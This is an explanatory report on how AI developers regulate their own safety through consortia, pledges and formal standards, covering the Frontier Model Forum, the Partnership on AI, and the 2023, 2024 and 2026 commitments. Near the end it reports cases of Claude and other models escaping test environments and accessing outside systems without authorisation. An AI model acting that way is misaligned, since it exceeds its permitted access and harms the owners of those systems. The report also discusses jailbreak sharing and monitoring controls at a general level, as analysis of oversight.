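# Industry self-regulation of AI safety and its relation to formal standards

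## Consortia, pledges and formal standards explained

Industry self-regulation means that companies set, and sometimes enforce, the rules that apply to them. Much of what frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have promised about safety takes this form, including which dangerous abilities they test for, how they protect their models from theft, and when they would hold back a release. Some of these rules come from a document written by one company, and others come from industry groups or from pledges signed by many companies. Some company practices also end up in formal standards that national delegations vote on. These documents differ in who had a say in the text, who checks compliance, and what a company loses by ignoring them, though people often call them all "standards" or "commitments".

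### Four arrangements

A consortium is a standing organisation of companies, sometimes with other members, that develops shared practices or specifications under its own rules. The best known in AI safety are the Partnership on AI, which also admits charities and universities, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers. Governments also convene consortia, such as the one run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation.

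A pledge is a text that companies sign to commit themselves to certain conduct, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Ministers and presidents often host the signing, which makes the pledge look official but gives the host no power to fine anyone. A pledge also needs no organisation behind it, so there may be nobody responsible for checking later whether the companies kept it.

A safety framework is a single developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The developer writes the policy, can amend it, and normally judges for itself whether it has complied.

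A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body has approved under published rules on consensus, balance, comment and appeal. Following one is usually voluntary and becomes compulsory only when a law or contract requires it.

A consortium can issue both formal standards and other documents, so the type of organisation does not settle whether a document is formal. AARST, a US association of radon specialists, runs a consortium that writes national standards. Its *Standards Development Policies and Procedures* (2026) has articles on openness, consensus, objections and appeals, and a separate one on "Publications that are not Standards". An AI consortium could also issue both kinds of document if it adopted such procedures and a recognised body accepted those procedures.

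### What makes a standard formal

The two usual reference points are the criteria of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and those of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that accredits US standards developers.

The WTO's interest comes from trade. A country can shut out foreign goods by requiring a standard that only its own firms meet, and the preamble to the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* records the members' wish that standards should not create unnecessary obstacles of this sort. In 2000 the committee in charge of the agreement adopted six principles for international standards, which the WTO (2017) reprints among the committee's decisions:

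- Transparency: the standards body announces early that it proposes to write a standard, allows adequate time for written comments, and takes them into account.
- Openness: relevant bodies from at least all WTO members can take part without discrimination at every stage, from the first proposal to the vote.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process must not favour a particular supplier, country or region, and it should try to reconcile conflicting arguments.
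- Effectiveness and relevance: standards should answer real regulatory and market needs and, where possible, set the performance to reach and leave the design open.
- Coherence: standards bodies should avoid duplicating or contradicting one another.
- Development dimension: developing countries should get practical help to take part.

Weiss (2016) reads the decision to mean that the process, not the name of the body, makes a standard international. The article was published by ASTM International, a private standards developer that gains from this reading. Still, the reading fits the decision's text, which contains no list of approved organisations.

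Unlike the six principles, ANSI's requirements include a right of appeal and a rule on the make-up of committees. For ANSI, due process means that anyone with a direct and material interest may state a position and the reasons for it, have that position considered, and appeal. Consensus does not require unanimity. AAMI, which writes medical device standards under ANSI's rules, defines it as substantial agreement among the directly and materially interested parties. Balance means that no single group, such as manufacturers, can dominate the committee. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) points out that most technical standards developers have adopted criteria of this kind, and that the sources include antitrust law, trade law and public procurement rules as well as institutional habit. Antitrust law is especially relevant to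 companies that regulate themselves, because competitors who meet in private to agree on how they will all behave can look like a cartel. An open, balanced procedure is part of their defence.

A formal standard moves through fixed stages. BSI, the British national standards body, lists them as proposal, drafting, public comment, comment resolution, approval and publication.

A formal process does not guarantee a good standard. The Laser Institute of America, which develops the US laser safety standards, explains in *Z136 Consensus Process* that ANSI approves the process behind a standard but not its content, and that appeals can raise only procedural faults, not technical ones. An engineer who thinks a safety limit is too lax can complain that the committee ignored the objection, but cannot ask ANSI to tighten the limit. A formal standard may therefore be weaker than a consortium's private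 rule on the same subject. The formal process does provide some assurance that the companies concerned did not write the text among themselves.

### The main bodies

The central international committee for formal AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC, its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology. Its members are national standards bodies, and companies can send experts through them. In December 2020, ISO counted 6 published standards and 31 participating members for SC 42. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 40 published documents, 61 active projects, 49 participating national bodies and 26 observers as of September 2025. Consortia can take part as liaison organisations, which review documents and contribute ideas, while the national bodies vote. ISO's list of liaison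 organisations includes the Partnership on AI, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks.

SC 42's European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, is a joint committee of two of Europe's recognised standards bodies and also issues formal standards. Some of these are meant to become harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has requested such a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law it covers. JTC 21 and SC 42 cooperate, and SC 42 plans a joint ballot with JTC 21 on specifications for the functional safety of AI systems.

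IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, issues formal standards through its own standards association. Individuals and companies can take part without going through a national delegation.

NIST is harder to classify because it is a US government agency and most of its AI documents are guidelines. For instance, it invites public comment until 22 February 2027 on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that an AI system gives its user. Public comment is one mark of a formal standard, but NIST settles the final text itself. The agency can issue formal standards in some fields. Under its *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), NIST's Information Technology Laboratory canvasses interested parties for evidence of consensus, and ANSI's requirements are the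 final authority.

The US government's centre for testing AI models, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". NIST now calls the centre the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It was using the new abbreviation by 24 November 2026, though its website still carries evaluations under the old one.

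CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and works with NIST staff to help industry write voluntary standards, but it does not issue formal standards itself. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the same division of labour for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), with industry leading and government facilitating. The Department of Commerce also gave the centre the aim of helping to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards", which is in tension with the WTO principle that no country's interests should be privileged.

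### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is any procedure that checks whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Specialists classify these procedures by how the checker is related to what is being checked.

In first-party checking, a company examines itself and vouches for the result. Its written assurance, for which it takes responsibility, is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. The supplier makes this declaration whether it uses its own laboratory or hires an outside one. In second-party checking, a customer examines its supplier, as when a bank sends its own staff to inspect a software vendor's security. A large customer can insist on this and walk away if it dislikes what it finds, but it looks after its own interests, and the public may never see the results. In third-party checking, a body with no stake in the sale does the checking. This is independent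 verification if the body neither belongs to nor answers to the company or its industry group. An inspection team employed by the industry's own association would not qualify, however competent its members.

First-party checking is a respectable practice, and many ordinary products reach the market on it. The WTO committee notes, however, that such a system often depends on adequate market surveillance, substantial penalties for false or misleading declarations, an appropriate regulatory environment and a product liability regime. Under those conditions, a company's statements are credible because someone else may test the product later and a court may punish a lie. Whether self-set AI standards deserve belief depends largely on whether comparable checks and penalties apply to a developer's statements about its own models.

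A further problem with third-party checking is that anyone can set up as an auditor. Other industries address this through accreditation, in which an authorised body formally confirms that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies also sign agreements to recognise one another's decisions, so that a certificate issued in one country is accepted in others.

For AI, part of the chain already exists. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and a certifier audits the organisation against it and issues a certificate. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certifiers, and a national accreditation body can use it to decide which certifiers to approve. The certificate covers the organisation's management and does not show that a particular model is safe. Schemes for assessing AI systems themselves were still in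 progress in September 2025, when ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed as ongoing a joint group on them with ISO's committee on conformity assessment.

### One rule in four forms

Suppose someone proposes an invented rule: test every model for cyberattack skills before release.

A company can write specific rules into its safety framework from the first day. It chooses the tests, the threshold and the consequence of crossing it. For example, it might withhold a model that breaks into a simulated corporate network until new safeguards are in place. But the company can also change the threshold as late as the week before a launch.

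A pledge has to suit every signatory, so its rule tends to be a single general sentence, such as "we will assess our models for cyber risks before release". Each company chooses its own tests. One might spend a month testing with outside experts and another an afternoon running a public benchmark, and both could truthfully say they had kept the pledge.

A consortium can close some of that gap by having its members' engineers agree on a common set of tasks, how many attempts a model gets and which tools it may use, so that results from different companies become comparable. The membership rules determine whether members must then run the tests.

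A standards committee would have to settle questions that consortia and pledges can leave open, such as whether a lightly retrained version is a new model and whether use inside the company counts as release. The wording must allow an outside auditor to judge compliance, and people who do not work for AI companies must have had the chance to object to it.

| Form of the rule | Who writes it | Who checks | What a breach costs |
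|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company | The company, unless it invites outsiders | Embarrassment, if anyone finds out |
| Pledge | The signatories, often with a government | Usually each signatory for itself; journalists and researchers from outside | Reputation, unless a regulator treats a false public statement as deception |
| Consortium rule | The members | The members or the consortium's staff, if the rules provide for it | At most, expulsion |
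| Formal standard | A committee under open procedures | The company, a customer or an accredited certifier | Loss of a certificate or contract; legal penalties only where a law relies on the standard |

A formal standard does not automatically require independent verification, a point in the last row that is often misunderstood. A company can declare its own conformity with an ISO standard, just as it can declare that it has kept a pledge. An outside auditor checks the claim only when a customer or the company itself asks for an audit, or when a law requires one.

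Formal standards also take time to write. In its 2025 plan, SC 42 set a 36-month horizon for several parts of its series on testing AI systems, and a horizon of five years or more for testing systems that keep learning after release. A company can rewrite its own framework in an afternoon. So companies tend to write the detailed rules for the newest models first, and those rules reach standards committees later, if at all.

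### From 2016 to 2026

Several large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and ISO and IEC created SC 42 the following year. Activity picked up again in 2023, after ChatGPT. In July, leading developers made voluntary commitments at the White House, and four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum. The US government announced its AI Safety Institute in November, and ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries pledged to publish safety frameworks. The US institute became CAISI in June 2025. On 29 September 2026, six companies made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Within days, the president announced a task force after a meeting with AI company leaders, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The task force is headed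 by Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), he could let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that would write and enforce safety and security rules for its own industry.

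## What AI consortia require of their members

Before admitting a company, some AI consortia require evidence that it reviews its models for danger, while others ask it only to endorse a list of principles. Consortia also differ in who may join, what text binds members, who governs and pays, what members must disclose, and what happens to a member that falls short. Of the four best-known consortia, the Frontier Model Forum has the strictest entry conditions. The Partnership on AI gives charities and universities a say, and the Coalition for Secure AI and the AI Alliance mainly produce tools and guidance. None of the four is known to have publicly punished a member for unsafe conduct.

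### Joining the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's June 2026 testimony to Congress, lists the same six members. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) notes that xAI is the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, but this counts only American companies, and no Chinese developer is a member either.

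The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed three admission criteria in 2024, and the Forum still used the same three headings at the end of 2025.

The first requirement is that an applicant must show it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. A model can therefore qualify even if newer models outperform it.

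The second criterion, a track record of safety, has three parts:

- The company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks.
- It must provide evidence that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment".
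- It must provide evidence that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.

Under the third criterion, the company must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

These conditions are stricter than a pledge because a company must produce evidence before it can join. But they test only whether a process exists, so a company whose review board has never delayed a release could still pass. Supporting third-party evaluations also does not oblige a company to submit every new model to one. The page does not mention any later check on whether members still meet the criteria.

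### Who runs the Forum and pays for it

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations, although it has a policy against lobbying. Its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, reproduced by the data site Siviq, describes a single class of voting members, each of which appoints one director. Only these members can admit new ones, so an applicant's competitors judge its safety record.

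The Frontier Model Forum's tax return lists four of its five voting directors as independent. Independence on that form depends on a director's pay from the organisation and business dealings with it, and all four worked for the founding companies. The fifth was the Forum's executive director. By late 2025 the board had a representative from each of the six members, and four of these representatives had "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles. The founders had planned some outside influence. In the Forum's July 2023 announcement, *Our purpose*, they promised an advisory board drawn from "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Forum's current description of its governance mentions the executive director and the board of member representatives, but no advisory board.

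The Frontier Model Forum collected $2 million in membership dues in its first year, almost all of its income, and spent about half of that, including $202,278 on legal fees. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $3 million for fiscal 2025. These totals are consistent with dues of about $500,000 per company, from four members at first and later from six. That is enough money for a small staff to convene experts and write reports, but not to inspect six of the world's largest AI developers.

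### Guidance and research grants

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a safety framework, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum advises on how to write these frameworks in a series of technical reports, which cover capability assessments, risk thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessments and, since February 2026, cyber risks. It presents the reports as best practice and does not make following them a condition of membership.

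A May 2025 brief from the Forum describes an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. A March 2025 brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: those to publish, those to share only with trusted experts, and those to keep private. The Forum calls the tiers preliminary thinking among its members, and a member that published less than the brief suggests would not be breaking a rule.

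The Forum also supports the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research, and made it available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Outsiders can use such tests to check a company's claims about its own model.

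The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, managed the fund at first. After the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, which is the developers' own association, took over. The Forum now decides which outside researchers get money to study the developers' models. This removes a layer of separation between the companies and the people who test their products, though it does not make the research biased.

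### How members warn one another

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement on sharing information about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that one company's testers find may also work on a rival's model, and the company previously had no agreed way to tell the rival. The Forum had spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers to settle the agreement's scope and legal protections. It had also tried the idea informally by helping to notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

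A company that wants to share something first has to fit it into one of three categories. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* defines them as follows:

- A vulnerability is a weakness or exploitable flaw that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functioning. Examples are jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model misbehave, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from.
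- A threat is directed at gaining unauthorised access to a model or manipulating it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they get in and what technical traces they leave.
- A capability of concern is an ability that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

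The testers' prompt is a vulnerability. If it makes the model give expert help with a dangerous virus, that help is evidence of a capability of concern. If a criminal group is already using the prompt, the group's identity may count as threat information. An accident without an attacker has no category of its own, so a company would have to report it as a flaw or as evidence of a capability.

The notice then goes only to other member companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the only nine purposes for which recipients may use it: detecting threats, developing models safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety guidance, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. For example, a company may turn a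 jailbreak that a rival reported into training data that closes a known safety gap, but may not use it to make its model more capable in general. Without such limits, a company might hesitate to describe a dangerous new ability, because rivals would also learn from the description how advanced its model is.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information confidentially, under legal and technical arrangements that the Forum says also protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum later added that the information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It has not described a specific flaw that a member fixed as a result or said how many notices members sent, so outsiders cannot tell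 how often companies use the channel.

Sharing is also voluntary, so a company that signs can still decide case by case what to tell its rivals. In testimony to Congress, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, called the arrangement a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" to which all members are party (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Forum's public accounts of it mention no deadline for sharing a discovery and no penalty for withholding one.

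Governments do not receive the shared information, though the Frontier Model Forum says it wants to explore sharing with them. The Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a public authority that a specified kind of event has occurred. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, it stated that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It also recommends that sharing a warning with other companies should not trigger a duty to report to a regulator, because companies would share less if it did. That fear is reasonable, since early warnings are often uncertain and a company's lawyers would advise silence. The recommendation also suits the members, because unless a separate law required a report, a company could tell five competitors about a serious flaw without telling any public authority.

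### The Forum in 2026 and the planned authority

The Forum published six issue briefs between January and July 2026, on subjects including the security of AI agents, testing in several languages, and adversarial distillation (training one model on another's outputs without permission). It also planned to try out information sharing with frontier developers that are not members. In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), ANSI quoted Meserole's support for a proposed US formal standard on managing frontier AI risks.

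The Frontier Model Forum's recent *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* looks more like a standard than the briefs do. It presents a method for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. Assessors score how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, which an outside auditor would need to know before relying on the method. Anyone may comment until 21 December 2026. The Forum will then revise the text in consultation with its members, so outsiders have no vote and no stated right of appeal.

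Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the Forum's founders, want to launch another organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to a report by The Information that Stan (2026) relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

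How the authority would relate to the Forum is unclear. Stan's account of the plan does not mention the Forum, and the three other Forum members are not among the companies it names. The Forum could handle research and confidential warnings while the authority sets rules, but the two could also overlap on testing, on which the Forum already publishes guidance.

In April 2026, before news of the plan, Thomas proposed building on the Forum instead. Thomas called it a "proto-SRO", an early form of self-regulatory organisation, that lacked a statutory basis, compulsory membership and government oversight. Under this proposal, Congress would create an agency to supervise the Forum and recognise it as the industry's rule-writing body. The planned authority would not supply what Thomas found missing, since the companies intend to launch it without government oversight. But certifying auditors and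 setting rules for incident reports would go well beyond anything the Forum does now. Three founders want a body for these tasks, which suggests that they do not think the Forum is enough as it stands.

### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is older than the Forum and has a much broader membership. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and it has since admitted more than 100 organisations, including universities, news organisations and civil society groups. Members do not have to build AI models. The Partnership is a charity funded by company contributions and foundation grants. Its founders designed the board to have equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors, so companies cannot outvote everyone else as they can at the Forum.

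Members endorse a set of tenets, one of which is to oppose uses of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. Others concern privacy, security and openness about research. The wording commits members to work towards these aims but lets each decide what they mean for a particular product. A police contractor and a human rights group could both endorse the tenets while disagreeing about whether anyone should sell facial recognition.

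The Partnership's more specific rules are in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, released in October 2023, which covers large models that other products build on. A developer selects its type of model, from narrow tools to frontier systems, and how it plans to release it, from internal use only to letting anyone download it. The guidance then lists recommended practices for that combination. It gives frontier developers the longest lists and advises them to begin with staged releases and restricted access. This is more useful than one rule for every model, but developers classify their own models, choose whether to follow the list, and do not have to report the result.

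*Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, which the Partnership published in February 2023, places greater demands on its signatories. It covers images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered, with separate recommendations for companies that build the tools, people who create content with them, and platforms and publishers that distribute it. Among other things, signatories should obtain consent from the people depicted and tell audiences what is artificial, using visible labels or hidden signals such as watermarks and C2PA metadata, which records where a file came from. Early supporters included OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC.

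Supporting organisations also agree to write a case study of how they applied the framework, which the Partnership publishes. The BBC described using face-swapping to hide interviewees' identities. The Canadian broadcaster CBC described considering AI for a similar purpose and deciding against it. Readers can compare and challenge the reasoning in these cases, which the Forum's confidential exchange does not allow. But each organisation chooses and writes its own case, and a company is unlikely to volunteer its worst failure.

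### The Coalition for Secure AI and the AI Alliance

The Coalition for Secure AI works to protect AI systems from attack. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies launched it in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards organisation. Companies pay to become sponsors, whose representatives sit on the governing board, while outside engineers can contribute to the technical work. Its working groups write guidance and build tools for checking where a model and its software components came from, preparing security teams for AI-assisted attacks, and designing secure agents, among other tasks. Sponsors agree to rules on participation and intellectual property, but they do not have to follow the guidance when securing their own models.

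IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 companies, universities and research bodies. It promotes open AI, meaning models, data and tools that others can inspect and build on. Its members work together on projects that include safety tests and better records of training data. A developer can join without publishing a safety framework or showing that it would delay a release. Membership is therefore weak evidence of how carefully a company handles its most capable models, although other developers may find the Alliance's tools useful.

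### Falling short, and leaving

The lack of known expulsions might mean that members have behaved well or that colleagues have corrected them in private. It may also reflect the Forum's admission criteria, which a member can still meet after weakening its safeguards considerably. Thomas wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic had abandoned a safety guarantee for new model releases and that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety testing before release. Both were still members that June. Neither change necessarily breached the criteria, which require a process that may delay a release but set no minimum testing time.

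The Forum also has practical reasons not to expel anyone. Its board consists of the companies it would have to judge, and expelling one of its six members could reduce its income by roughly a sixth. Expulsion would cut the company off from warnings about jailbreaks and attacks, which could make its models less safe. A fine or a public reprimand would avoid that problem, but the Forum has announced no system for either.

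In the best-known break with the Partnership on AI, the international digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020 because it thought the companies were doing too little. In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking and that membership had not led companies to consult civil society groups systematically. It also wanted outright bans on some technologies, including facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and thought the Partnership was unlikely to take that position.

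The resignation is one member's judgement, and other civil society groups stayed, but it shows the weak point of a mixed membership. Board seats let outside groups influence what the Partnership publishes but give them no power over what Amazon or Google sells. A dissatisfied group can argue, or leave and say why. Baidu, the first Chinese company to join, also left in 2020, reportedly because of the cost of membership.

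The four consortia compare as follows on the five questions.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI | Coalition for Secure AI | AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Frontier developers that show a safety record | Companies, universities, media and civil society groups | Companies as sponsors; outside engineers can contribute | Companies, universities and research bodies that support open AI |
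| What binds members | Admission criteria and a voluntary sharing agreement | General tenets; extra undertakings for supporters of the synthetic media framework | Rules on participation and intellectual property | No safety conditions for joining |
| Who governs and pays | Member companies do both | A mixed board; companies and foundations pay | Sponsors, under OASIS Open | Members, with IBM and Meta as founders |
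| What members disclose | Safety guidelines in public; warnings to other members if they choose | Case studies, from supporters of the synthetic media framework | Nothing about their own models' safety | Nothing about their own models' safety |
| What happens to a member that falls short | No known sanction or expulsion | No known sanction or expulsion; Access Now left in protest | No known sanction or expulsion | No known sanction or expulsion |

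## What companies promise when they sign a pledge

Most members of these consortia have also signed pledges. Signing a pledge usually takes less effort than joining the Frontier Model Forum, but a precisely worded pledge can bind a company more tightly than membership does. How tightly it binds depends largely on whether an outsider could tell that the company had broken it. Anyone could check a pledge such as "We will publish our cyber test results on the day we release a model," whereas almost any conduct is consistent with "We will take cyber risks seriously."

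A clause is easier to check if it names an act, such as publishing or hiring, and a date for it. It also helps if the clause sets a threshold for how much is enough or what triggers the duty, and names a recipient outside the company who will notice if nothing arrives. Few clauses in AI pledges have all four details.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments, and more companies joined later. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The table applies the four questions to each commitment.

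| Commitment | Act | Date | Threshold | Outside recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws) | Test with staff and independent experts | Tied to major public releases | No pass mark | The public, through company reports |
| Information sharing | Set up or join a forum | None | None | Other companies and governments |
| Protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Restrict access and watch for insider threats | None | Same protection as the company's most valuable secrets | None |
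| Rewards for finding flaws | Run a bounty, contest or prize | None | No minimum reward | People who report flaws |
| Marking AI-made images and sound | Build watermarks or records of origin, and a detection tool | None | "Robust", without a definition | Users |
| Public reporting | Publish a report on each significant new model | Tied to release, without a deadline | "Significant", without a definition | The public |
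| Research on societal risks | Give such research priority | None | None | None |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | Support research and development | None | None | None |

Public reporting is the easiest commitment to check. Each report should cover the safety evaluations the company ran, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. If a company releases a major model without a report, anyone can see that it is missing. A report with little detail is harder to challenge, partly because companies may leave out results on dangerous capabilities if they think publishing them would be irresponsible.

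The commitment on weights is just as specific, but it concerns the company's internal practices. The company should give access to the weights only to staff who need it for their jobs, and should run a programme to detect insider threats. Outsiders would probably learn that a company had broken this commitment only after a theft or a leak.

Some of the wording leaves a company room to do very little. The duty to mark AI-made content applies only to systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking system, and there is no deadline for developing one. A company still working on its watermark years later could release image generators without marks and not break the commitment. The red-teaming commitment requires companies to test and disclose, but not to act on the results. A company that found a serious danger, disclosed it and released the model anyway would have kept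 this commitment, even though the document's introduction refers to a duty to make products safe before the public gets them.

A scope clause also limits the commitments that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so those commitments covered no model on the market on the day of signing.

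The clause is also ambiguous about later models. It includes no measure of overall power, so a company whose model beats GPT-4 at coding but loses to it at mathematics could argue that the pledge does or doesn't cover that model. "Current" might mean July 2023, in which case the pledge covers almost every flagship model of recent years. It might also mean the day of each new release, in which case the pledge covers only models that beat all their rivals, and a company that always came second would never have to publish a report.

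The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but the text does not specify who decides when that has happened. The Biden White House presented the pledge as a first step towards "binding obligations" and wrote that managing AI's risks would require new laws, oversight and enforcement.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, set a deadline, which the White House text does not. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France and Samsung from South Korea, as well as the largest American developers. They promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Because the frameworks had to be public, anyone could have checked which companies had failed to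 publish one by the time the summit opened.

The commitments let each company set its own risk threshold. Its framework has to explain what level of risk it would consider intolerable, how it would stay below that level, and what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. This is the most demanding promise in any of these pledges, but it can become meaningless if the company defines the limit too narrowly. Suppose a framework sets the limit at a model that can plan and carry out a cyberattack on a power grid without human help. A model that lets a small criminal gang do the same with a few hours' guidance would fall below the limit, and the company could release it without breaking its commitment.

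Other clauses have exceptions built in. Companies should be open about how they carry out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should also explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by saying that none do.

Still, the Seoul approach gives outsiders more to check than a list of good intentions would. A company that publishes a framework puts specific promises on record, and researchers can compare them with what the company does, although it can rewrite the framework later.

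### The White House accord of September 2026

In August 2026 the US government completed a framework for reviewing new models but reportedly did not publish the text. The public therefore cannot tell what actions, dates or thresholds it contains. If a company ignored the framework, perhaps only the company and the government would know.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed on 29 September, is at least public, since President Trump posted it on Truth Social. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures. The title uses Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

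*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. A White House statement in December lists SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon reportedly did not sign, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. All six companies are American, so the accord covers fewer countries than the Seoul commitments.

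The accord's core is a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, under which companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
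- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from everyone involved, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Real incidents prompted the wording on hacking. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. The companies come closest to promising a result in this part of the accord, and the owner of a hacked system might discover a breach without the company's help. But "unintended" leaves room for dispute, since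 the company is the main source of evidence about what it intended. The rest of the commitment on internal controls sets no threshold, so even a weekly look at the monitoring data might satisfy it.

The commitment to an internal team requires little of large developers. Most already employ people who check safety measures, and a company could comply by renaming an existing group. Mascellino's account of the accord mentions no minimum size or budget for the team, and no power to stop a release.

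Outside assessment is the accord's biggest advance on the 2023 pledge. Under that pledge, independent experts helped test models by attacking them, but no outsider had to check whether the company's own procedures worked. Under the accord, an auditor assesses the company's controls, but controls can work as designed and still be lax. If a company sets an alarm to sound only after a model has tried to break into a hundred systems, an auditor could truthfully report that the alarm works. The value of the assessment also depends heavily on who qualifies as an auditor.

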